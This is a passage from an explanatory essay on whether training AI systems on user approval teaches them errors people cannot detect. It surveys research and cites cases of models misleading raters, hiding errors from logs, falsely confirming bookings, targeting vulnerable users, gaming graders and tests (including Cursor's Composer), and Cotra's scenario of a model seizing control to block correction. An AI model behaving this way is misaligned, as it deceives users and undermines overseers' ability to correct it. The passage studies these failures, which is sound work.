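Sharma and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Users choose whether to rate a conversation, and they tend to rate ones they find very good or very bad. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, even though a user may have liked one part and disliked another. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. The results come from one company's chatbot, and other chatbots behave differently and have different users.

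A conversation with the potential for harm may also have been good for the user. In one of the study's artificial examples, someone with a report due at five, laundry to do and no food since waking asks the AI to decide what to do first. One answer tells the user to stop and eat, and the other gives the same advice but adds that the user knows the situation best. The researchers' grading system counted the first answer as disempowering, though many people would sensibly prefer it. Users probably rated some risky conversations highly just because they were grateful for clear advice.

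The share of ratings that were thumbs-up rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, while moderate or severe potential for harm also became more common in the rated conversations. A developer who looked only at the ratings would have seen steady improvement. Most users may well have been better off, since better models make fewer of the basic mistakes that annoy people. Sharma and colleagues suggest that this could explain part of the rise in risky conversations, because as complaints about basic failures become rarer, other kinds of conversation make up more of the rated sample. They couldn't separate this effect from changes in the models or in who uses them.

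User ratings affect a model only if the developer trains on them, so the researchers also tested whether a reward model would favour risky answers, as users' thumbs ratings seemed to. Anthropic had trained this reward model, which Sharma and colleagues call a preference model, to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

One Claude model wrote 3,600 conversations that ended with an opening for a harmful reply, such as a user asking for confirmation of a conspiracy theory. The study kept the 360 most likely to draw such a reply from another model told to be as validating as possible. Claude Sonnet 4.5, without those instructions, then wrote 32 answers to each, and a grader marked the ones that encouraged a false belief or took over the user's judgment.

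Finally, the researchers drew $N$ of the 32 answers and kept the one the reward model scored highest. This method, *best-of-N sampling*, imitates training without changing the model. With $N = 1$ the reward model has no influence, and its influence grows with $N$. Harmful answers would become more common as $N$ grew if the reward model favoured them, and rarer if it penalized them.

The share of harmful answers stayed close to where it started. For comparison, the researchers used two artificial scoring rules, one that chose a harmful answer whenever it could and one that always avoided harmful answers. There were enough answers of both kinds for a reward model to have raised or lowered that share.

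The reward model could still score the wrong answer higher in individual cases. For the overworked user, it gave the commanding answer 0.838 points and the more deferential one −0.139. If these scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the lead of 0.977 means people would choose the commanding answer about 73% of the time. But that example also shows that scoring an answer higher when the grader labels it harmful isn't always a mistake. The grader also sometimes gave different marks to answers with no apparent difference.

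This result is more encouraging for developers than the thumbs ratings, because a reward model with honesty among its aims didn't reproduce the users' apparent preference for risky conversations, though it didn't correct the problem. OpenAI's main signal had similarly restrained sycophancy before the April update. The prompts were artificial and deliberately difficult, so the test can't show how often the problem matters in ordinary use.

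### A rating needs a rater who recognises the harm

The Claude ratings suggest that a harm lowers a rating only if the user recognises it before she rates. One can estimate how many users would have to do so. Suppose that a pleasing wrong answer gets a thumbs-up from 90% of the raters who don't recognise the error and 10% of those who do, and that an honest answer gets one from 80%, about the average for Claude. If $k$ is the share of raters who recognise the error before rating, the wrong answer's thumbs-up rate is

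$$0.9(1 - k) + 0.1k = 0.9 - 0.8k$$

The wrong answer gets the better rating unless $k$ is above 12.5%. All of these numbers except the 80% are invented. Nearly everyone recognises that a crashing script has failed, so its approval rate falls to about 10%. The cold remedy's approval rate stays at 90% no matter how long the developer waits.

During the chat, the wrong tax answer also gets 90%. Two years later, after the audits, it gets 86% if 5% of taxpayers have noticed the error, as in the earlier table, and everyone rates the answer again. It still rates higher than the honest answer because most people who received it were never audited. The honest answer could rate higher if people who feel misled are much more likely to leave a rating than satisfied ones. If training also makes wrong answers more convincing, $k$ would be lower still.

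Developers know that quick ratings can mislead them. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement after the rollback, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. By August, according to *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), it had changed how it used feedback and was working on measures of long-term usefulness. It also looks at whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, reasoning that people come back to a useful product.

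Return visits reveal some failures that a thumbs rating misses, such as when a user gives up on a chatbot without saying why. But HH had also done well on daily return. A long-term measure of satisfaction gives users more time to discover an error but does not make them any more likely to recognise one. The taxpayer who thinks she has saved money on her home office will probably come back next week.

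## Does training on approval select for errors that are harder to find?

The chance of noticing an error depends on the kind of error and on the user, but training also changes which errors a model makes. If training penalizes only the errors that are noticed, it removes those and leaves the rest, so the remaining errors are harder to find, on average, than the original ones.

### How correction changes the mix

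Imagine a model that gives 100 wrong answers, 50 with easy errors and 50 with hard ones. Raters notice 80% of the easy errors and 10% of the hard ones, and each round of training fixes exactly the errors they noticed. (All of these numbers are invented.)

| Rounds of correction | Easy errors left | Hard errors left | Chance that raters notice a given error | Errors that raters miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
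| 0 | 50 | 50 | 45% | 55 |
| 1 | 10 | 45 | 23% | 43 |
| 2 | 2 | 41 | 13% | 37 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 36 | 11% | 33 |

After three rounds the model makes about 37 errors instead of 100, and nearly all of them are hard to find. A given error is about a quarter as likely to be noticed as before, so the loss from discovery would have to be about four times as large to discipline the model as strongly.

A user who relies on the model no more than before is still better off, because the errors that raters miss have also become rarer. But she may start to rely on it more. If she is as observant as the raters, she used to catch 45 errors for every 55 she missed. Now she catches 4 for every 33 she misses, so she may conclude that the model is hardly ever wrong.

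The figures in the table also depend on training replacing each noticed error with a right answer. But a wrong answer that nobody catches would also avoid the penalty. If half of the noticed errors turn into right answers and the other half into hard errors, the number of errors that raters miss rises from 55 to 63 after one round and is still 59 after three. The total number of errors falls from 100 to 66 over those three rounds, so the model looks better and is more accurate, but it misleads people more often than it did at the start.

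A robot experiment shows that training can leave behind hard-to-find errors even when it doesn't reward fooling the judge. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to place a cube in a tray while an AI judge assessed its attempts through a camera. Only the simulator's record of success counted in training. The success rate was 66.8% without training and 97.0% with it. In one common failure, the arm held the cube above the tray floor without letting go. The judge wrongly classified this as success in 5.0% of attempts without training and 0.9% with it.

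But among the failures of this kind that remained, the judge missed 50.0%, up from 31.1%. The trained arm more often held the cube below the tray's rim, which hid the gap from the camera. In a separate test, the judge passed 148 of 160 cubes held below the rim and none of 160 held above it. Part of the increase came from the way the researchers updated the arm's settings, because updating them without favouring successful attempts also raised the miss rate, to 41.4%.

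When the judge sets the score, training can add failures where the judge is weak. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which training a robot on a learned reward increased both its successes and the number of times it handled the wrong object. Training on true task completion did not significantly increase wrong-object failures.

### A test with human evaluators

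In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on approval makes a language model's errors harder for people to find. They used two small models, each with about 7 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers), and compared people's judgments of answers the models gave before and after RLHF.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, or word fragments, and wrote an argument for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, the model wrote a program to solve a problem, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests. The researchers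 sampled 250 questions for each task and paid evaluators more for correct judgments.

Wen and colleagues used three different training scores:

| Task | What training rewarded | Rise in approval | False approval rate before | False approval rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | A reward model's prediction of how people would judge such arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | A reward model's prediction of which chatbot answers people prefer in general | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
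| Programming | Passing the two easiest tests for each problem | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The programming score was modeled on the evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. A program counted as truly correct only if it passed the full set, which averaged 34 tests.

Correctness barely improved in any of the three setups, so almost none of the extra approval came from more correct answers. Wen and colleagues calculated the *false approval rate*, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accept as correct, only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. That rate therefore rose because wrong answers to the same questions became more convincing, not because the model had learned to answer the easy questions and only hard ones were left.

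The evaluators hadn't become careless either. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after training, and their time on the programs rose slightly, from 540 seconds to 558. Before training, the reading model's answers sometimes supported one option and then the other, which exposed the error. After training, they consistently supported the wrong option and backed it with more convincing fabricated evidence.

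Even in code, where errors are often easy to find, training made the programs harder to read and better at passing the kinds of tests that people write. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test an evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness and had people evaluate answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false approval rate rose much less than in the main experiment. This suggests that the flawed score, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the problem. A developer choosing between these models by approval could have picked the less accurate one. In the reading task, the control rewarded only the choice of option, so the arguments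 stayed unconvincing and evaluators often said they were unsure.

### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on the reading experiment but found serious problems with it, described in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). The training code had cut passages to roughly a tenth of their average length. They estimate that this removed the information needed to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward models received no passage at all. The model being trained therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward models could judge little except how plausible an argument sounded. When they reran the original setup, the trained model answered about 98% of the questions with the same letter.

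The researchers then repaired the setup that used general preferences by giving the full passage to both the model and the reward model, replacing Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and having the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49%, about what guessing would give, to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its score rose. The original result therefore depended partly on the older model or the way it was prompted, as well as on the missing text.

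Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain the other two setups. They found that the code for the programming experiment had truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have favoured dense, unreadable code. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, so we can't tell from either study how large the effect would be in a current model.

Wen and colleagues told their critics that they had limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators also lack full information. The original paper doesn't mention this, and the critics are right that the paper no longer supports a claim about ordinary RLHF. But the repaired experiment is useful evidence about when approval training works. Training made the model more accurate once the reward model could check the answer against the passage. Raters who judge the home-office answer without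 looking up the tax rule are more like the reward model that never saw the passage.

### Evaluators who see part of the work

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a mathematical account of this problem. An AI does a task and the evaluator sees only part of what happened, such as a log. She forms a belief about the rest and rates the work accordingly. If $G$ is the true value of the work and $G_{\text{obs}}$ is the value she expects from what she can see, then

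$$G_{\text{obs}} = G + E^+ - E^-$$

where $E^+$ is the amount by which she overestimates the work and $E^-$ the amount by which she underestimates it. With enough ratings, ordinary RLHF favours the behaviour with the highest average $G_{\text{obs}}$. A model can raise that average by doing better work, by increasing her overestimates or by reducing her underestimates.

If the behaviour that looks best is not the best, it must have a higher average $G_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower average $G$ than the best behaviour. The equation then implies that $E^+$ is higher, $E^-$ is lower, or both. Lang and colleagues call a higher $E^+$ *deceptive inflation*, and they call a lower $E^-$ *overjustification* because the model has given up real value to make its work look good. This is, in outline, their central theorem, which assumes that the same events always look the same to the evaluator.

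In one example, an AI installs software and a user rates the AI's work from the log. When an installation fails, the AI can leave the error message in the log or suppress it. A user who finds no message can't tell whether the AI hid a failure or never tried to install the software.

Some invented numbers show how this goes wrong. Half of all installations succeed, and a success is worth 6 points. A visible failure is worth −4, and a hidden one is worth −5 because the user doesn't know to repair anything. Not trying is worth 0. If the user thinks a silent log has a 20% chance of hiding a failure and otherwise means that nothing was tried, she rates it at −1. Leaving errors visible then gets an average rating of (6 − 4)/2 = 1. Hiding them gets (6 − 1)/2 = 2.5, although its true average value is only (6 − 5)/2 = 0.5. Hiding errors gets a lower rating than showing them only if the user thinks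 a silent log has more than an 80% chance of hiding a failure.

Making users more suspicious has its own drawback. In a second example, a successful installation leaves no message by default. If a user assumes that no message means the AI skipped the installation, she teaches it to print long logs she doesn't want to read. A taxpayer who distrusts short answers may teach a chatbot to add citations that she will never open.

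The theorem applies to fully optimized models, and the examples are deliberately tiny, so they can't show how common either problem is. Lang and colleagues also tried to fix this by building the evaluator's limited view into the training calculation. In four small tests, ordinary RLHF never found the best behaviour. The corrected method found it in three, though they consider one of those successes luck. The correction requires knowing what the evaluator believes about things she can't see, which would be difficult with real people.

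*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that if an evaluator makes mistakes that a model can learn to predict, a sufficiently capable model trained to match the evaluator will answer questions the way the evaluator expects, even when the expected answer is wrong.

### Training on what users like

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced without regard for truth. The researchers tested a shopping assistant before and after training it for immediate user satisfaction. A customer wanted some feature, such as 5G on a phone, but could see only the price. Depending on the case, the assistant was told that the cheapest product had the feature, told that it lacked the feature, or given no details.

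When the product lacked the feature, the assistant claimed the feature was present 11.8% of the time before RLHF and 67.9% afterwards. When information about the feature was missing, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The researchers also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers, and these estimates changed much less than its claims did. More accurate product information would therefore do little to fix the problem. A customer might notice the missing feature soon after the phone arrived, but she would already have rated the answer. These figures come from a small 2024 model, and commercial developers rarely train for immediate satisfaction alone.

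Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) come closest to showing an easily found error turn into one that is harder to find, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, an assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the assistant learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

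A traveller would discover this false booking confirmation at the airport, if not before. Williams and colleagues used a second AI to remove harmful conversations from the training data, and the false confirmations stopped. But the assistant then learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by raising doubts about the trip, and the second AI often failed to recognise this as harmful. A user who decides to stay at home never finds out that the booking system was broken. Screening did reduce harmful behaviour in several of the other settings.

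In another setting, simulated users described personal problems, and only 2% of them gave high ratings to harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from background details and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. This weakens the argument that one careful user's discovery can protect everyone, because a journalist or auditor who tried the model would probably be among the 98%. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language also showed no difference between the trained model and the original. The users were simulated and their vulnerabilities were fairly obvious, so a model might learn less efficiently from real feedback. But the Claude ratings suggest that some real users also reward answers that mislead them.

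### Whether checking can improve faster

All of this assumes that checking stays the same while the model changes. A developer can give raters more time, have an AI critic point out possible mistakes, or replace their judgment with an automatic test. In the example of 100 wrong answers, suppose the chance of catching a hard error doubles after each round, from 10% to 20%, then 40%, then 80%. After three rounds, 22 errors would remain, and the next check would catch 80% of them. This improvement would come from better checking before release, so it would not show that later discovery keeps a model honest.

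The broadest evidence comes from *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of mistakes by the automatic checkers that score answers in training. *Checking the Checkers* concludes that the harm depends less on how often a checker is wrong than on whether the model can find a mistake and trigger it repeatedly. In one study, researchers reversed the scores on a random 40% of questions, and the model still reached 72% on a maths test, compared with 76% when every score was right. In another, researchers made the checker accept any answer containing a certain word, and accuracy was 0.6% instead of 85.6%.

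Models don't always exploit a flaw they could find. Gaps in one set of programming tests let wrong programs pass, which raised training scores without lowering accuracy on new problems. These wrong programs did not become more common over 800 steps of training. Approval training can spread errors that are hard to find, but whether it does depends on the model and the checker.

Checking works best in mathematics and programming. Rule-based checkers in mathematics reject many right answers but rarely accept wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which training with a check in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs, gave nearly the same results as training on known answers (35.40 against 35.56, averaged over nine tests). But Lean can't check whether the formal statement expresses the intended problem. For AI agents that use software tools, closing loopholes in the graders cut successful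 exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing how often the agents completed their tasks.

Medicine and science are harder, because an AI judge usually marks each answer against a list of criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured how many of the criteria that models newly gained credit for during training were credited wrongly. With a weak judge, the share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. This is encouraging evidence that a good enough judge can stop errors from shifting towards those it misses. But a judge can't credit anything missing from the list. When other AI judges compared answers without the list, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of the questions.

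A developer can also keep changing the checker so that the model has no fixed target. *VeriFine* (2026), which deals with reasoning about the physical world, describes retraining the judge when progress stalls, using the current model's failures and some help from human labels. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out some criteria at random at each step so that a model can't rely on a template. The company in Cheng and Reshidi's model could avoid checks because it could predict them, and randomness makes checks harder to predict.

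*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a separate auditor that checks the training records for signs of exploitation. Gupta and Joshi report that such an auditor flagged all six training runs in which a model had learned to exploit its judge.

These defences have limits. In one surveyed study, retraining a judge on inputs that had fooled it cut its wrong approvals during training from an average of 655 to 42, but a new search still found inputs that fooled the improved judges 9% to 31% of the time. Adding more judges may not help much either, since nine leading AI judges shared so many mistakes that together they were worth about two independent votes.

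A better judge may also teach a model less than hoped. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) studied models that could decline to answer. The judge's knowledge of which answers were right corrected only about one in a hundred answers to new questions. The wrong answers the judge had accepted didn't spread to new questions either, but as few as twelve rejected answers could make a model decline to answer a whole category of questions.

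Most of the evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. Few of the models were large, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Only seven studies tested a defence against exploitable errors during training. Aids for human evaluators, such as AI critiques and generated tests, had received even less relevant testing by 2024, when a review by Wen and colleagues found that most studies had not tried them on subtle, misleading errors.

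Checking is weakest where there is no agreed answer to check against, as with advice about opening a café. In one creative-writing test, a model trained with a more careful AI judge learned to fool even the judge the researchers used as their standard, and won 89.6% of its comparisons.

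## Can training wait for real consequences?

A developer could wait to see what happens after a model gives an answer, then train the model on that result rather than on how much people liked the answer. This is *outcome feedback*, a training score computed from actual results, with or without a human rating. For example, advice on a café's business plan could be scored by whether the café stays open, whatever an AI judge thought of the plan. Models that write code already get outcome feedback within seconds. For advice about taxes or cafés, the developer would have to wait much longer, work out whether the advice made any difference, and collect enough cases to distinguish good advice from luck.

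### Delay, tracing and noise

An audit decision that arrives after the developer has replaced the model can still help train the next one, if someone kept the conversation and the tax rules haven't changed. But the next model may make different mistakes. If it answers questions about home offices correctly but gets company cars wrong, two years of audit decisions about home offices won't correct those mistakes.

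It is harder to tell whether the advice caused a result, since a café can fail for many reasons. A developer can address this by randomly choosing half of the people who ask to get one kind of advice and giving the rest another. Bad weather and rising rents then affect both groups about equally, so a large enough difference in their results probably comes from the advice.

A comparison like this could even expose the useless cold remedy, although no single user could. A few days after the advice, the developer could ask several hundred users how they felt. If those who took the remedy were no better off than those the chatbot told to rest, recommending the remedy would earn no extra score.

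The comparison needs so many people because good advice often turns out badly and bad advice often turns out well. Suppose good advice raises a café's chance of surviving from 50% to 60%. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

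The formula gives 385 cafés in each group, and a slightly more exact version gives 388, so the developer needs about 390. If good advice raises the chance of survival only to 55%, each group needs about 1,560. The developer of a popular chatbot could easily find that many people with the same tax question, but probably not that many similar cafés.

Asking people to rate the results introduces another error. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey told participants about decisions such as a physician's choice to perform a risky operation. Participants knew everything the physician had known and how the operation turned out. They thought the physician had reasoned better when the operation went well, although those who were asked said that results shouldn't affect their judgment.

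Over thousands of cases this bias partly cancels out, because good decisions have good results more often. It does more damage when bad advice usually works. Suppose insurance for a tenant's belongings costs $200 a year, and an uninsured tenant has a 1% chance of losing $30,000. Going without insurance costs $300 a year on average, so buying it is the better choice. But if the chatbot tells tenants to skip it, a year later 99 out of 100 have saved $200 and are happy with the advice. A score based on money would include the hundredth tenant's loss in full, but the developer would need about 7,000 tenants in each group to detect the $100 difference reliably.

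### Training on forecasts

Forecasting avoids some of these problems, and several research teams have used it to try outcome feedback on language models. A forecast doesn't usually change the event, so researchers can score many forecasts against the same result, whereas a café owner can follow only one plan. Researchers can also avoid the delay by using past events and showing the model only news from before they happened.

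Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a model with 14 billion parameters on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events, and later on another 100,000 computer-generated ones. The model read news headlines from before a certain date and gave a probability $p$. Its score was

$$-(p - y)^2$$

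where $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The average of these squared errors is called the *Brier score*. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

This rule rewards a model for expressing the right amount of uncertainty. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 70% has an expected error of 0.21, while a forecast of 100% has an expected error of 0.30. Raters who like confident answers would push the model toward the 100% forecast.

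The researchers combined seven forecasts from their best model and got an average error of 0.190 on 1,265 later questions. The untrained model had an error of 0.215, and OpenAI's o1, probably a much larger model, had an error of 0.202. Polymarket's own prices had an error of 0.151, well below all three.

Training on real results still caused problems. One common training method divides each score by the spread of scores on the same question, which shrinks the penalty for confident mistakes. A model trained this way put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, with many at exactly 0% or 100%. Without the division, the figure was 7.9%, but the model sometimes wrote gibberish or switched between English and Chinese.

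A larger model improved more. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,120 questions whose answers became known within days or weeks. Its Brier score on 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus fell from 0.247 to 0.179, better than the 0.211 of a model seven times its size.

In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues trained a model that also searched for its own evidence. It scored 0.254 on 265 questions, practically the same as Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256, at about 5% of the cost. If the score works as it did in the 2025 study, answering 50% every time would have done slightly better than either model, so the questions must have been hard.

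All three studies used past events. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead waits for events to happen, though only for a day. Every evening, an AI agent forecasts 500 events due the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall between 84 and 85°F. The following evening, the system looks up the results and trains the agent on them. Three small models generally became more accurate over eight days of training. The agents could consult betting sites, so some of the improvement may have come from looking up other people's forecasts.

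On average, 35.65% of the results weren't available at the scheduled time, and Han and colleagues dropped those questions. Dropping them probably matters little for questions about the weather. But a developer that trained a chatbot only on results available by the next evening would include scripts that crashed and exclude all audit findings.

Training on past events could help with the tax answer. A developer with old tax returns and the auditors' decisions could train a model to predict which deductions auditors allow, without waiting two years. A developer could also train a model on past cafés, but predicting which ones survive is different from knowing what would help them. If cafés with expensive furniture survive more often because their owners are rich, a model could predict survival well and still be wrong to recommend expensive furniture.

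### Code that users keep

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, trains its models on what users do with the code they suggest. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a feature that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of the scoring rule, the model gets 0.75 points if the user accepts a suggestion, loses 0.25 if the user rejects it, and gets nothing if it makes no suggestion. If $p$ is the chance that the user accepts, the expected score for making a suggestion is

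$$0.75p - 0.25(1 - p) = p - 0.25$$

Cursor's training favours a suggestion only if users would accept it more than a quarter of the time. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Cursor could release a version and collect the data for the next round of training within two hours.

Accepting a suggestion is closer to approval than to an outcome, because the programmer usually hasn't run the code yet. Cursor's coding agent, Composer, gets feedback a little later, generally within an hour. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company turns users' responses into training scores and can release an improved version every five hours. In an A/B test, edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. The signal was noisy, so training needed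 large batches of data, with billions of tokens in each round.

An edit that stays in the code has passed a harder test than one a user has merely accepted. But a script that silently skips customers with accents in their names might stay there for years.

Composer also found ways to raise its score without doing better work. At first, Cursor discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue one deliberately when it was likely to fail at a task. Later, the model learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the scoring rule both times.

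### Early signs of late results

If the final result takes too long, a developer can train on something that usually predicts it. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) develops a formal way for economists to do this when an experiment's results take years to arrive. The method combines two datasets. One comes from the experiment and records who received a treatment and what happened to each person soon afterwards. The other follows different people for longer and contains both early signs and final results. The researcher uses the second dataset to learn how early signs predict final results, then applies that prediction to everyone in the experiment. The estimated long-term effect is the difference between the average predictions for treated and untreated people.

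"The Surrogate Index" tests whether early results can predict long-term ones, using data from a job training programme in four places in California. It sets aside the long-term results for one of them, Riverside, and predicts them from early records of work, earnings and welfare payments. The prediction is based on how early and later results were related in the other three places. Six quarters of data were enough to come close to the programme's actual effect on employment over nine years.

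In the 2025 version of the paper, Athey and colleagues give three conditions for the method to work. People who got the treatment must be comparable with those who didn't, as in a randomized experiment. Early signs must predict final results in the same way in both sets of data. And the treatment must affect the final result only through the early signs. Researchers can't confirm this last condition from the two sets of data alone.

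Flattery would break that last condition. Suppose that among past café owners, 70% of those who were satisfied with a chatbot's advice after a month went on to succeed, compared with 50% of the others. A new model raises the share of satisfied owners from 60% to 80%, so the index predicts that the success rate will rise from 62% to 66%. That may be about right if the new model satisfies owners by giving better advice, but if it does so by praising their plans, the success rate may not rise at all.

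Technology companies use simpler early signs every day. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. They largely agreed that a change that looks good in a short test seldom turns out to be bad in the long run. At Netflix, for example, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 tests. But the exceptions included changes to the quality of what users see:

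| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality controls, including one against clickbait, for a random group | More activity after a month | Less activity after two years |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | 0.5% less viewing after three weeks | More viewing after three months |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time spent at first | More time spent after a year |
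| Bing made its search results worse | Users put more effort into refining searches | Users came back less often |

These cases support the idea that poor quality eventually drives users away, and they show that this can take up to two years. But most people can tell when clickbait has disappointed them. The long-term measures all track how much people used the service, so they don't show whether users would also leave a chatbot whose wrong answers they never discovered.

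Trying to improve an early sign can also make it a worse predictor of the later outcome. One workshop participant gave the example of a platform where people who are active after seven days also tend to be active after 60. A team could raise the seven-day figure by sending everyone a notification every seven days, without making anyone more likely to stay. Training a model on an early sign creates the same risk on a much larger scale.

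OpenAI recognised part of this problem in its August 2025 statement. It said that it doesn't measure ChatGPT's success by time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked. But the return visits that OpenAI does track can mislead in both directions. Someone who learns that her café plan won't work may have no further questions. If the chatbot wrongly tells her that the plan is excellent, she may come back every day for months to ask about menus, leases and staff.

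*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a study of customer revenue, found that a good combination of early signs beat the obvious one, early revenue. Researchers used this combination, called a surrogate index, to choose which customers to target. After the first month, the index's estimates of the treatment's effect were indistinguishable from those based on 18 months of actual revenue. Choosing customers by their revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing approach. However, revenue is much easier to measure than whether advice was true, and Sigerson and colleagues warn that no early sign is a substitute for a well-run long-term experiment.

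### Rewarding how results appear

Waiting for results gives a model more time to influence what the developer sees. Suppose an AI agent does a taxpayer's accounts for two years, and its score depends on whether she passes her audits. The agent could claim only the deductions she is entitled to, but it could earn the same score by learning to keep false claims just small enough to avoid an audit.

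Cotra's 2022 essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* takes this worry much further. It describes a hypothetical company that uses human feedback to train a powerful model, called Alex, on many kinds of tasks. People make mistakes when they score Alex's work, so a model that works out what they will reward can score higher than one that is simply honest. The company might wait to see how things turn out, then lower the scores for actions that had bad results.

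Cotra answers that waiting for real consequences still rewards a model for preventing the correction. In the extreme case, before anyone realises what Alex is planning, it gains enough control to stop the company from changing its scores. No later discovery can then discourage the actions that gave it control. The argument is about a possible future system and depends on two large assumptions: that the model can take control, and that training has made it pursue high scores or some other goal that control would serve.

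Some evidence now suggests that training can make models pursue high scores. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that its *grader*, the automated process that scores its work, rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy learned the reverse.

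Both copies then faced a programming task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. With an earlier version of the model, the copy that believed the grader rewarded completion broke the promise 40% of the time, and the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty did so 24% of the time. With a version from late in the run, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the model's honesty had come to depend much more on what it believed the grader rewarded.

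*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) also reports results from applying the same method to preferences about coding style. An OpenAI model that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. A second model trained to cheat, Kimi K2.5, shifted far less. None of these tests involved results that arrive months later, but a model that pursues its grader's approval would have no reason to take account of the taxpayer's real situation beyond what the developer records.

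One proposed remedy is to stop training on later results altogether. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, at Google DeepMind, call their method *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours an action if it leads to a high total score over all the steps that follow. MONA scores each action separately:

$$r_{\text{MONA}} = r^I + r^A$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer expects to work. It gains nothing from an early step that secretly makes a later score easier to earn.

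Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three artificial settings:

- A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, so that a bad program would pass them.
- A language model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. The researchers had arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's finances did so only 70% of the time.
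- A simulated agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the game once it saw this happen. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera with one box so that it could score with both.

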